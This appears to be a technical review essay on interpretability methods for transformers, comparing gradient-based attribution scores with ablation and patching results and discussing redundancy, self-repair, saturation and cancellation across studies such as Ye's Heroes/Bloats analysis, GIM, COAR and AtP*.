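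| Layer | Mean gradient norm | Heroes | Bloats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.139 | 6 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.172 | 1 | 21 |
| 2 | 0.093 | 7 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.052 | 17 | 0 |

Bloats are mostly in the first two layers, and more than half of the Heroes are in the last. With a cutoff of 4 or 8 instead of 6, layer 1 still has the most Bloats and layer 3 the most Heroes, and the counts are too uneven to be due to chance. Ye suggests that early layers extract broad features, which gives them large gradients, while later layers make the comparisons needed for sorting.

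The table could also mean, more simply, that the norm mainly reflects depth. Layer 1 heads have gradients 3.3 times as large as those of layer 3 heads, so they will tend to rank high whatever they do. Michel and colleagues rescaled their mask gradients within each layer to remove this kind of difference. Ye doesn't report a comparison within layers, which would show whether the norm distinguishes important heads from unimportant ones at the same depth.

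Gradient norms also shrink with depth on reversal, where the correlation is high (0.72). A score that mostly reflected depth would rank components well if the important ones were in early layers and badly if they were in late layers. Some of the correlation on reversal may therefore come from the same bias that makes the norm less accurate on sorting.

Ye also argues that particular heads have stable roles, because head 3 in layer 3 was a Hero in seven of the ten sorting models, and heads 1 and 3 in layer 1 were each Bloats in six. However, the evidence supports stable roles only for layers. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so head 3 in one model has no particular connection to head 3 in a model trained from another seed. The 21 Bloats in layer 1 average 5.25 per head position, so six is unremarkable. With 17 Heroes in layer 3, at least one of the four positions would reach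 seven by chance about a quarter of the time.

### Removing Heroes and Bloats

When Ye removed the top two Heroes together from the reversal models, accuracy fell by 36.4 percentage points on average, compared with 10.1 points for the top two Bloats. In the sorting models, removing the Bloats lowered accuracy more, by 25.4 points compared with 13.9 for the Heroes.

Much of the reversal result follows from the definitions, which makes it weaker evidence against the gradient than it seems. A component counts as a Hero partly because its measured effect is large, so removing Heroes should do a lot of damage. Even with random numbers in place of the gradients, the average Hero would rank between 15th and 16th out of 20 by measured effect, counting up from the smallest, and the average Bloat between 5th and 6th. The abstract cites the 36.4-point drop as evidence of what gradients overlook, but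 the drop comes from the task on which the norm ranks components well. It does show that a score with a correlation of 0.72 can still put a few very important components near the bottom, which matters to anyone deleting the low-ranked ones.

The definitions favor Heroes, so they can't explain the sorting result. If the result is real, the norm did better than single ablations at finding a pair of components whose joint removal does serious damage. But the Bloat figure has a standard deviation of 23.2 points across models, and the 11.5-point gap between the two averages is only about 1.5 standard errors, so more models would be needed to determine which is truly higher.

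### The 14-fold ratio

Ye attributes the sorting result to redundancy. If several components can do the same job, removing one has little effect because the others still do it. As evidence, Ye compares removing each Bloat alone with removing a model's Bloats together.

| Seed | Rank correlation | Accuracy before removal (%) | Average drop for one Bloat (points) | Drop for joint removal (points) |
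|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0.55 | 78 | 9.0 | 14 |
| 123 | 0.64 | 78 | 4.0 | 52 |
| 456 | 0.00 | 65 | 9.5 | 41 |
| 789 | 0.21 | 64 | 1.3 | 36 |
| 1010 | 0.26 | 66 | 2.5 | 61 |
| 2020 | −0.18 | 67 | 3.6 | 53 |
| 3030 | 0.41 | 72 | −1.3 | 10 |
| 4040 | 0.15 | 73 | −0.5 | 73 |
| 5050 | 0.49 | 72 | 1.0 | 26 |
| 6060 | 0.20 | 72 | 2.7 | 72 |
| Average | 0.27 | | 3.1 | 43.8 |

If the effects of single removals added up, removing two Bloats would be expected to cause a drop of 6.2 points, the sum of the single drops. The actual drop of 43.8 points is about 7 times that. Ye presents the excess over what single removals predict as a ratio of 14, which comes from dividing 43.8 by 3.1, the average single drop.

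The joint removals probably involved more than two Bloats. The paper doesn't say how many, but removing the top two lowered accuracy by 25.4 points, not 43.8. The accuracies and joint drops are all whole numbers. If the single drops were too, two of them could not average 1.3, but three could (4/3). Ye counted 35 Bloats among the heads of ten models, which suggests about 3.5 per model. With that many, the additive prediction is about 11 points and the ratio is about 4.

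A fourfold excess is still large, but it doesn't establish redundancy, because measuring accuracy can produce such an excess without it. Suppose the right number leads its closest rival by 3 logits, and removing any one of four heads shrinks the lead by 1. Removing one head leaves a lead of 2, so the answer stays right, but removing all four leaves a deficit of 1, so the answer is wrong. In terms of accuracy this looks like redundancy, even though the effects on the logits add up exactly and no head compensates for another. Repeating the ablations and measuring the logit difference instead would distinguish redundancy from this threshold effect.

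Ye also gives no matching figures for Heroes or for random sets of the same number of heads. Removing any three or four of a small model's 16 heads could do disproportionate damage.

If redundancy makes the norm inaccurate, the models with the largest joint drops should have the lowest rank correlations. The rank correlation between the two columns is about −0.5, which is in the predicted direction, but with ten models this could be chance. It could also arise because models in which the norm does badly tend to have more Bloats to remove.

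Two of the models, seeds 42 and 123, had accuracies of 78%, above Ye's stated limit of 75%. Including them doesn't favor Ye's conclusion, because they had the two highest rank correlations and excluding them would lower the sorting average from 0.27 to 0.19.

### Gradients of the loss and drops in accuracy

The gradient norm is computed from the loss, while the measured effect is a drop in accuracy, and the two depend on different examples. For each number in the answer, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability $p$ that the model gives to the right number. Its slope with respect to the right number's logit is $p - 1$, which has size 0.01 when $p$ is 99% and 0.9 when $p$ is 10%. The gradient therefore comes mostly from answers the model gets wrong or is unsure about.

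Accuracy, however, can fall only on lists that the model gets right before the ablation. A component that many correct answers depend on could have a small gradient and a large measured effect, which would make it a Hero even without any redundancy. Measuring the increase in loss after each ablation, instead of the fall in accuracy, would remove this difference.

The accuracy rankings may also be noisy. If Ye tested each ablation on 100 lists, as the whole-number accuracies suggest, a 3-point drop is a net loss of three correct lists, and the order of the less important components depends on very few examples. Huang checked for this kind of noise by comparing rankings from separate halves of the prompts, but Ye reports no similar check. An unstable ranking would correlate poorly even with a score that measured importance perfectly.

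The gradient norm is the only gradient score in the study, although Ye blames "first-order" gradient attribution in general. Computing mask gradients and attribution patching estimates on the same 19 models would take little extra compute and would show whether the failure extends to scores that, unlike the norm, predict the effect of a specific change.

### Other tests in small models

Attribution patching can also fail in small models, even when it is compared with the same intervention it approximates. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, trained two-layer transformers with about 104,000 parameters to track nested brackets. At each position, the model outputs the type of bracket, how many brackets are open and whether the sequence is still valid. For each of ten components, McCann multiplied the gradient of the loss by the mean activation minus the current one, and compared the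 result with the change in loss under mean ablation. Both measurements used the same component, replacement value and metric, so any mismatch is an error in the gradient estimate. Across five models, the Pearson correlations between the two were −0.63, −0.22, −0.19, 0.11 and 0.59.

McCann attributes the mismatch to gradients becoming small and noisy once training has converged, which makes them poor predictors of the effect of a large change. These models get almost every answer right, so the loss is nearly flat around the current activations, but it can still rise steeply further away. Ablating one head that helps count open brackets raised the loss by 23. Attribution patching might work better with a metric that doesn't flatten out when the model is confident, such as a logit difference.

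Integrated gradients with 32 points on the path correlated above 0.9995 with the measured effects in all five models. Because only one component was changed at a time, completeness guarantees this agreement apart from numerical error, and McCann treats it as a check on the calculation. The same comparison on Pythia-70m, a small pretrained language model, gave correlations of 0.05 for attribution patching and 0.98 for integrated gradients. That test removed whole layers, so it had only six data points, but it shows that the problem also occurs outside artificial tasks.

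In other small models, gradient scores agree closely with causal importance. Miller and colleagues used a gradient score to perfectly recover the circuits of two compiled programs, one of which reverses a sequence, much like Ye's easier task. A compiled model is an easier test than a trained one, but the result is consistent with the high correlation Ye found on reversal.

*InterpBench* (2024) uses more realistic models, which are small transformers trained to contain a known circuit. It scores each search method by how reliably it ranks connections in the circuit above the others. Integrated gradients for connections did about as well as ACDC, which ablates connections one by one, and the difference was not statistically significant.

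The most favorable claim for gradients concerns inputs. Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, trained transformers to forecast synthetic time series in which they knew which past values caused each new one. They first prove a result about the process that generates the data. For a past value $x_j$ and a new value $Y$, let

$$H_j = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(Y \mid X)}{\partial x_j}\right)^2\right],$$

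where $X$ is all the past values in the window and $p$ is the true probability density. Under standard assumptions, $H_j$ is above zero exactly when $x_j$ is a direct cause of $Y$. If the slope is zero everywhere, then $x_j$ tells us nothing about $Y$ that the other past values don't. A direct cause would tell us something more, unless several influences happened to cancel exactly, which the assumptions rule out. They also rule out hidden common causes that would create misleading links, and effects within a single time step.

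The theorem separates causes from non-causes but doesn't imply that a larger slope means a larger effect. It applies to a trained transformer only as far as the model has learned the true process. In practice, Wang and colleagues used a version of gradient × input with adjusted rules for the nonlinear parts of the network, and averaged its absolute value over many examples.

They then intervened on each input by shifting it one standard deviation, and found the average change in the model's forecast "highly correlated" with these scores on both linear and nonlinear data. They show this in scatter plots but give no correlation coefficient. The agreement was closer on linear data, where the model recovered the causes more accurately and a single slope describes the whole effect of a shift.

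This result supports gradient scores in general more than it contradicts Ye. Wang and colleagues score inputs, not components, and their scores account for the size of the input, while the weight-gradient norm doesn't account for the size of any change. Averaging over many examples also helps, because an input whose slope is zero in one example can still get a high score from others. Their task is also easier in one respect, because each variable has only about three direct causes among all the past values of at least ten variables. A score can therefore correlate well with the intervention results just by separating the few inputs that matter from the many that don't. In Ye's models, the score has to rank 20 components, many of which do something useful.

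### Open questions for GPT-2 and LLaMA

Ye leaves three questions open. The first is whether Heroes and Bloats occupy the same layers in pretrained language models such as GPT-2 or LLaMA. The second is whether the classes hold up under activation patching in models other than the one in the preliminary check. The third is whether the early Bloats are traces of shortcuts that the models learned first, which one could test by following the components through training.

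As of December 2026, there appears to be no published replication in a pretrained model. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) compares accumulated gradients in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Gemma 3 1B and EuroLLM 9B with the change in accuracy when a head has to give almost all of its attention to a chosen token. Its score and intervention both differ from Ye's, so it can't show whether the layer pattern holds in pretrained models.

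Ye expects the mismatch to be worse in language models because they are more complex and contain more redundancy. That may be right, but gradient scores could also be more accurate in larger models. Ye's models have four attention heads per layer, so removing one changes the layer more than it would in GPT-2 Small, which has twelve. First-order estimates tend to be better for smaller changes. The weight-gradient norm might not benefit, since it is not a first-order estimate of the effect of removing a head.

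A replication in GPT-2 Small would be easier to interpret. The model has 144 heads and 12 MLP layers, so correlations between unrelated rankings would have a standard deviation of only about 0.08. A value of −0.18 would therefore be evidence that the norm ranks components backwards.

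## Redundant and compensating components

Ye says redundancy explains why components can have high gradients even though removing them does little damage. But redundancy can also make a gradient vanish. Which of these happens depends on how one component compensates for the loss of another.

### Two toy examples

In the first example, two components feed an output that either of them could produce alone:

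$$M = \min(1,\; a + b), \qquad a = b = 1.$$

The sum $a + b$ is 2, which is above the ceiling of 1. A small change in $a$ leaves $M$ at 1, so the gradient with respect to $a$ is zero. Setting $a$ to zero lowers the sum to 1, so ablating $a$ has no effect on $M$ either. The same is true of $b$. Ablating both, however, lowers $M$ from 1 to 0.

Here the gradient and single ablation both give a score of zero to the only two components. A study that used single ablations as its standard would count this as a success for the gradient. Integrated gradients also give zero if $a$ moves alone. If $a$ and $b$ move to zero together, the slope is 0 for the first half of the path and 1 for the second, so each component gets half the loss.

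In the second example, a backup produces nothing until the main component falls below 0.9:

$$M = a + \max(0,\; 0.9 - a), \qquad a = 1.$$

The gradient with respect to $a$ is 1, so to first order, ablating $a$ should reduce the output by 1. The output actually falls by only 0.1, because the backup then supplies 0.9. Ablating both reduces the output by 1. The backup's gradient score is zero, and ablating it alone changes nothing, so neither gradient scores nor ablating one component at a time would find it.

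Ye's explanation is that every member of a redundant group gets a strong gradient although none is indispensable. That fits the main component in the second example but not the first example, where redundancy removes the gradient. So even if the excess damage from Ye's joint ablations reflects redundancy, redundancy alone doesn't explain why those components had high gradients. It would help to know whether the remaining components change their output when one is removed, but Ye did not measure this.

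### Self-repair in pretrained models

The first known case of self-repair in a language model comes from the indirect object identification (IOI) task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) identified three attention heads in GPT-2 Small that copy the right name to the output. When they replaced the outputs of all three with averages over prompts containing three unrelated names, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They searched again for heads that directly affect the logits, found new ones that had taken over, and labelled the top eight as backups. Before the ablation, four of the eight already behaved much like the name-copying heads, while the other four attended to both names equally or favoured the wrong one.

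Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout caused this self-repair. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, which could make the network robust to missing components. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ruled this out as a general explanation in *The Hydra Effect*, where they found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout.

McGrath and colleagues compared two measures of a layer's importance on 1,209 factual prompts. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer, with every other layer held fixed. The total effect is the change in that logit when they ablate the layer and let the later layers recompute. They used resample ablation, with replacement values from 15 other prompts. In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at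 least as large because ablating a layer can also disrupt the layers that rely on it.

Two responses compensated for part of the lost logit. A later attention layer often contributed more to the answer, and late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit between the direct effect and the compensation explained 92% of the variance across prompts.

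These were ablations of whole layers on one kind of prompt. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on ordinary text from the training data, in models including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-7B. They define self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the right token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has repaired 0.3.

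Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied a lot across heads and tokens. On some tokens the repair exceeded the original effect, so removing the head raised the correct answer's logit. Averaged over all tokens, repair was incomplete. Rushing and Nanda find this somewhat reassuring for circuit research. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so an ablation that understates their effects will still identify them. Components near the cutoff may be misclassified.

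Part of the repair comes from layer normalization rather than from another component taking over. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to its length. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, and dividing by a smaller number amplifies everything that remains, including the other contributions to the right answer. A 2% reduction in the factor can add 0.2 to a logit of 10. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this step makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, though they limit the figure for each token to between 0 and 100% and treat the result as a rough indication. The effect can be especially strong with zero ablation. Zeroing one head of Pythia-160M reduced the factor on every token they examined, compared with about 91% of them under resample ablation.

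### Repair that a gradient can include

The self-repair figures compare direct effects with total effects, so they do not measure the error of a gradient score. Because backpropagation also runs through the later layers, the gradient with respect to a head's output includes how those layers would respond to a small change. The gradient score therefore estimates the total effect, and it is inaccurate only if the later layers respond differently to a large change.

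Rushing and Nanda give an example in which the gradient fully accounts for a later component's compensation. An early component adds $x$ to a logit, and a later one reads that contribution and cancels 70% of it. Ablating the first component removes both its contribution and the cancellation, so the logit falls by $0.3x$. With $x = a$, the metric is $a - 0.7a$, whose slope is 0.3 everywhere. The table compares this case with the two toy examples, showing the loss from changing $a$ from 1 to 0.

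| Compensation | Metric | With the other component fixed | Gradient estimate | Measured by ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either component is enough | $\min(1, a+b)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A backup switches on | $a + \max(0, 0.9-a)$ | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| A later component cancels part | $a - 0.7a$ | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

A self-repair study would find a lot of repair in both the second and third rows (0.9 and 0.7), but the gradient is wrong only in the second. The study would find no repair in the first row, although the two components there are fully redundant.

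There is good evidence that cancellation accounts for a large part of self-repair. Two heads in GPT-2 Small oppose the correct name on IOI. *Copy Suppression* (2023) measured how each later head's contribution to the logit difference changed after ablation of the three name-copying heads, and the two opposing heads accounted for 39% of the total repair. Rushing and Nanda found individual neurons that do something similar. In Llama-7B, the last-layer neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. Such neurons typically opposed the correct answer before the ablation and opposed it less afterwards. Different neurons did this on different prompts.

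Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, go further and argue that apparent backups are generally "counterweights" that already oppose the signal before any ablation. They tested this on true and false statements in four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues moved these neurons in steps from their normal value ($\lambda = 1$) to their value on a matching statement with the opposite truth value ($\lambda = -1$). At each step they measured the contribution of later components, mostly neurons, to the verdict. A backup that switches on should stay flat at first and then rise. A counterweight should follow a straight line,

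$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda,$$

where $\gamma_r$ is negative if component $r$ opposes the signal and $\text{own}_r$ is the part that doesn't depend on it.

Of 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ predicted the results at two others with a typical error of 9% of the component's range. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads that the experiment could test also showed this linear pattern, and all seven were counterweights.

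If compensation is linear, the slope in the unmodified model already includes it, so self-repair should cause little disagreement between gradients and ablation. That would fit Nanda's finding that attribution patching works well for head outputs on IOI. But the lines describe averages over prompts, so the response on a single prompt may be less linear. Ahmad and colleagues selected components whose weights promote or suppress words for "true" and "false", which could leave out other kinds of backup. The response also levels off when they push the neurons beyond $\lambda = -1$. Zero ablation sets a neuron to a value that has no fixed place on this scale, so it may fall outside the range where the response is linear.

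### Repair in larger models

Ye expects more redundancy in language models than in small ones. On IOI, at least, self-repair becomes weaker with size. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, studied six Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order. In each, they zeroed increasing numbers of the heads that retrieve the right name. They then split the resulting loss in the logit difference exactly:

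$$H = D - R - B - N.$$

Here $D$ is the direct contribution of the removed heads, and $H$ is the loss that reaches the output. The other terms are the repair from three sources: $R$ from heads that suppress the right name less after the removal, $B$ from the remaining heads and MLP layers, and $N$ from the final normalization. In GPT-2 XL, for example, removing ten heads led to 0.97 logits of repair, with 0.32 from $R$ and 0.51 from $B$.

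The same number of heads contributes different amounts in different models, so Gupta and colleagues compared the Pythia models after removing heads that had together contributed 0.5 logits. The smallest model repaired about 0.55 logits, slightly more than it had lost. The largest repaired about 0.12, leaving a loss of 0.38. The loss before repair was about an eighth of the full logit difference in both models, so relative damage doesn't explain why the smallest model repaired more.

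Much of the change comes from weaker suppression in the larger model. Suppressing heads normally reduce the right name's lead by about 1.1 logits in the 410M model and 0.2 in the 12B model, so the larger model has less suppression to release. Other attention heads also compensate less, making up for about 80% of what remained after this release in the smallest model and about 9% in the largest.

The overall trend was the same in a second model family, OPT. But the trend comes from only one task, and McGrath and colleagues found 70% repair in a 7B model when they ablated whole layers on factual recall. Rushing and Nanda also found self-repair across a range of model sizes. The evidence gives little support to the idea that self-repair must get worse as models grow, but it doesn't show that self-repair disappears in large models.

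### Redundancy inside an attention head

The first toy example has a close counterpart inside attention heads. A head's queries and keys give each position a score, and softmax turns the scores into attention weights that sum to 1. Edin, Csordás and colleagues (2025), in *GIM*, consider a head with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. Ablating the first score moves all the weight to the second position, which has the same value, so the output stays at 1. Ablating both scores moves the weight to the third position, and the output falls to 0.

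The gradient has the same problem. If $s_j$ is the weight on position $j$ and $g_j$ is the slope of the model's output $z$ with respect to that weight, the slope with respect to the score $a_j$ simplifies to

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j\,(g_j - \bar g), \qquad \bar g = \sum_k s_k g_k .$$

A score matters only to the extent that its position's $g_j$ differs from the weighted average $\bar g$. If all the positions with substantial weight carry the same useful information, each of their $g_j$ is close to $\bar g$ and every score's gradient is near zero. Because queries and keys affect the output only through these scores, gradients and single perturbations both underrate the queries and keys, along with any earlier components that help set them.

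Edin and colleagues tested how common this is by ablating the two largest scores in an attention pattern separately and together. In Llama-3.2 1B on a fact-checking dataset, the joint effect was often larger than the sum of the separate effects. They estimated the effects from gradients at the attention weights and did not rerun the later layers, so the results exclude compensation elsewhere in the network and apply only to the attention head itself.

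Their method, GIM (gradient interaction modifications), leaves the forward pass alone and changes the backward pass in three ways:

1. It recomputes the softmax at a temperature of 2, which spreads the weights more evenly.
2. It treats the layer normalization factor as a constant.
3. It halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two computed quantities, such as a query and a key.

The first change makes positions with little weight count for more. For example, weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 become about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.09. With the values above, the difference $g_j - \bar g$ for the first position rises from 0.02 to 0.09, and its gradient at least doubles. The third change prevents double counting. Gradient × input assigns the full product $xy$ to both $x$ and $y$, and halving the two scores makes them add up to $xy$.

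Edin and colleagues evaluated GIM on seven models of 1 to 9 billion parameters and six datasets. One of their measures was comprehensiveness, the average relative drop in the output as input tokens are removed from highest score to lowest. For Llama-3.2 1B on the fact-checking dataset FEVER, comprehensiveness was 0.62 for GIM, 0.39 for gradient × input and 0.28 for integrated gradients. AttnLRP, an earlier method that also modifies the backward pass, reached 0.60 and did better than GIM on some other combinations of model and dataset. When they scored internal representations in Llama-3.2 1B, GIM did better than attribution patching and integrated gradients in the early layers, but integrated gradients did slightly better in the middle and late layers.

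The second and third changes together improved the scores substantially in every model. The softmax change improved them further in most models but sometimes worsened them in Qwen-2.5 1.5B. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that the softmax change also alters gradients in other ways, so they can't be sure it helps because it corrects for redundancy.

GIM's scores do not estimate the effect of removing one component, and they aren't meant to. For example, GIM holds the normalization factor constant, although a real ablation would change it. Edin and colleagues defend this with an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner at the same moment and either shot alone would have been fatal. They argue that both soldiers are responsible, and that a component that contributes only after an ablation should get no credit. By this standard, both components in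 the first toy example deserve credit, but only the main component does in the second. An ordinary gradient meets this standard in the second example but not the first. Someone who plans to delete components needs a different standard, because the backup becomes important once the main component is gone.

### Ablating sets of components

Ablating one component at a time can't show how components depend on one another. A complete account would require measuring the output with every possible set of components removed, and $n$ components have $2^n$ such sets. Ye's models have 20 components and so about a million sets, few enough to test, but GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads and about $2 \times 10^{43}$ sets.

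Wang and colleagues ran into this problem when they checked whether their IOI circuit was complete. If it was, removing any subset of its heads should have the same effect on the circuit as on the full model. The circuit has 26 heads and so about 67 million subsets. Random subsets, and subsets made up of all the heads with one function, showed little discrepancy between the two. But a greedy search, which added heads one at a time to make the discrepancy as large as possible, found subsets with discrepancies of up to 3.09 logits, or 87% of the model's original logit difference.

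One way to use a limited number of joint ablations is to fit a simple model to them. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, call their version COAR (component attribution via regression). For a given input, they repeatedly zero a random fraction of the components and record the output. They then find the scores $w_i$ and constant $b$ that minimize

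$$\sum_{C}\Big(b + \sum_{i \notin C} w_i - f(C)\Big)^2,$$

where $C$ is a set of removed components and $f(C)$ is the output without them. The score $w_i$ estimates how much component $i$ adds on average when a random selection of the others is missing.

The main tests used image classifiers. One was ResNet-50, a convolutional network whose 22,720 filters were treated as components. Each ablation removed 5% of the filters, and 100,000 ablations were run for each image. The output metric was the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit. The results of new random ablations were then predicted by adding up the filters' scores. The correlation between predicted and actual outputs averaged 0.65. The best of the four baselines, which scored each filter by the exact effect of ablating it alone, reached 0.34.

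The other baselines all used gradients and did worse. One multiplied the weight gradient by the change in the weights, which is a first-order estimate of the single-ablation effect, and the other two were adaptations of integrated gradients. Even a perfect estimate of single-ablation effects would have reached only 0.34, so most of the shortfall would remain if gradients predicted single ablations perfectly. The comparison also favours COAR, since its scores come from the same kind of random ablation as the test. Shah and colleagues report that COAR's scores are also predictive for the language models GPT-2 and Phi-2.

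The fraction of components removed affects how well regression detects redundancy. If each component is removed independently with probability $p$, the regression score in the first toy example is $p$, because removing $a$ matters only when $b$ is also removed. The table gives the scores for both examples, again as losses.

| Component | Gradient estimate | Ablated alone | Regression, $p = 0.5$ | Regression, $p = 0.05$ |
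|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example, $a$ or $b$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Second example, $a$ | 1 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.145 |
| Second example, backup | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.045 |

Removing half the components at random gives both members of each pair a substantial score, and the two scores add up to the true joint loss of 1. Removing 5% gives scores close to those from single ablation. But a large network with half its components missing may no longer perform the task, leaving little performance left to attribute to any component.

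A single score per component also doesn't show which components are redundant with each other. In the first example with $p = 0.5$, the scores correctly predict a loss of 1 from removing both components, but they also predict a loss of 0.5 from removing one, when the actual loss is 0. Adding a term for each pair would fix this, and testing every pair is feasible in GPT-2 Small, which has 10,296 pairs of heads. Pairs would still not be enough for IOI, where Wang and colleagues had to remove three heads together before they noticed the eight backups. Researchers can instead train a mask over all the components at once, but this searches for one useful set and does not measure how the components interact.

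## Saturation, cancellation and curvature

Attribution patching is exact when the output metric is a linear function of the patched activation. A backup component that switches on partway through the change in activation breaks this condition. So do saturation and cancellation, which Kramár and colleagues identified as the two main reasons attribution patching misses important components. *When Attribution Patching Lies* treats the errors more generally as a result of curvature and tries to predict and correct them using second derivatives.

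### Saturated attention

When a single key changes, the attention weight on its position follows a sigmoid curve, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ measures how far that position's score is ahead of the others. At $z = 6$, the weight is 0.9975. If patching the key lowers $z$ to 0, the weight falls to 0.5, a change of −0.498. But the curve is nearly flat at $z = 6$, with a slope of 0.0025, so the gradient estimate of the change is only −0.015, about 34 times too small.

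In the opposite direction, from 0 to 6, the slope at 0 is 0.25, so the gradient predicts a rise of 1.5, about three times the actual rise. In a search, an overestimate like this wastes one forward pass, while a false negative (a score wrongly close to zero) can make the search miss the key.

Kramár and colleagues looked for such false negatives in Pythia-12B, using a prompt that gives the city as Barcelona and asks for the country, with Beijing as the contrasting city. They used gradients to score each head's query, key, value and output separately at every token, then compared the resulting ranking with one from activation patching. Many keys and queries ranked far lower by gradient than by measured effect. Patching many of these greatly changed an attention weight, as expected if saturation was the cause.

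Their repair recomputes the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network:

$$\hat I_{QK}(n) = (s' - s)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial s}.$$

Here $s$ is the original set of attention weights and $s'$ is the set after patching query or key $n$. For a key, the estimate sums this product over all positions that can attend to it. In the sigmoid example, suppose the metric rises by 2 for each unit of attention weight. The plain gradient predicts a change of −0.03, while the repaired estimate is −0.995, which is exact if the rest of the network is linear.

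A key affects the attention from every later position, so recomputing the softmax for each key would take on the order of $T^3$ operations on a prompt of $T$ tokens. Kramár and colleagues reduce this to $T^2$ by using the fact that changing one key leaves the ratios between the other weights the same. If the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the first falls to 0.2, the other two share the remaining 0.8 in the ratio 3 to 2, which gives 0.48 and 0.32. The whole correction takes less compute than two forward passes.

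On the city prompt, this removed most of the false negatives among the attention components. Redundant keys still score zero, because patching one of them alone has no effect (GIM addresses that case). The correction applies only when the patched component is itself a query or key, so an earlier head that acts through a saturated attention pattern still gets an ordinary gradient score.

MLP neurons can saturate too, but this problem is easier to solve. Patching a neuron before its nonlinear function has the same effect as patching it after, because the function turns the patched input into the patched output. The gradient estimates differ because only the estimate made before the function approximates the function as a straight line. Kramár and colleagues therefore score neurons after the function. In Pythia-410M, *When Attribution Patching Lies* found a median error of 35.2% for estimates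 made before the function and 4.3% for those made after it.

### Cancelling effects

A component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers can have opposite signs, as when a later component counteracts it. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.95, for a total of 0.05. If the gradient gives the direct effect correctly but overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 5%, the estimated total is 1.00 − 0.9975 = 0.0025, which is 20 times too small. If it underestimates the size of the indirect effect by 5% instead, the estimated total is about 0.10, which is twice the true value but won't cause anyone to miss the component.

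Kramár and colleagues' repair, GradDrop, disrupts the cancellation by blocking one layer at a time. For each layer $\ell$, it sets the gradient that passes through that layer's output to zero and recalculates every component's estimate, $\hat I_\ell(n)$. This is equivalent to holding the layer's output fixed. The final score averages the absolute values:

$$\hat c(n) = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big|\hat I_\ell(n)\big|,$$

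where $L$ is the number of layers. The sum has $L$ terms, but blocking the component's own layer always gives zero, so the formula divides by $L-1$.

In the example above, suppose the model has 12 layers and the whole indirect effect passes through one later layer. Blocking that layer leaves only the direct effect, 1.00. Blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten leaves the estimate at 0.0025. The GradDrop score is $(1.00 + 10 \times 0.0025)/11$, or about 0.093. The true effect is 0.05, so the original estimate was 20 times too small and the GradDrop score is about twice too large. The score is useful for deciding what to patch first, but it has no sign and doesn't estimate the patching effect.

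GradDrop needs $L$ extra backward passes, or about half as many if one reuses intermediate results. On the Barcelona prompt, it greatly improved the ranks of the three neurons that attribution patching had underrated most. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as the total effect, so indirect effects cancelled about 81% and 92% of the direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so cancellation between direct and indirect effects can't explain its low score. Two indirect routes may have cancelled each other.

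Cancellation this close tends to depend on the prompt, so averaging over many prompt pairs removes much of the problem, and GradDrop helps less.

### The cost of finding the largest effects

Attribution patching with both repairs is called AtP\*. Kramár and colleagues judge it by how many forward passes a researcher needs to find the $K$ components with the largest measured effects. The count includes the passes needed to compute the estimates and those needed to patch components in descending order of estimated effect until all $K$ are found. A perfect ranking would need $K$ passes.

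They compared it with searches that use no gradients:

- patching components one at a time in random order;
- patching random subsets, and comparing the average effect of subsets that contain a component with that of subsets that don't;
- patching fixed blocks of components, then the members of the blocks with the largest effects;
- doing the same with blocks nested inside larger blocks.

The tests covered Pythia models with 410 million, 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 12 billion parameters. Plain attribution patching needed far fewer passes than the gradient-free searches, and the repairs reduced the number further. Pythia-12B has 36 layers of 20,480 neurons, so patching every neuron separately at each of the Barcelona prompt's seven tokens would take about 5.2 million forward passes. GradDrop's 36 backward passes take about as much compute as 72 forward passes. That is negligible by comparison,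 but it is noticeable to someone who wants only the top ten components, and it is wasted if there are no cancellations to find.

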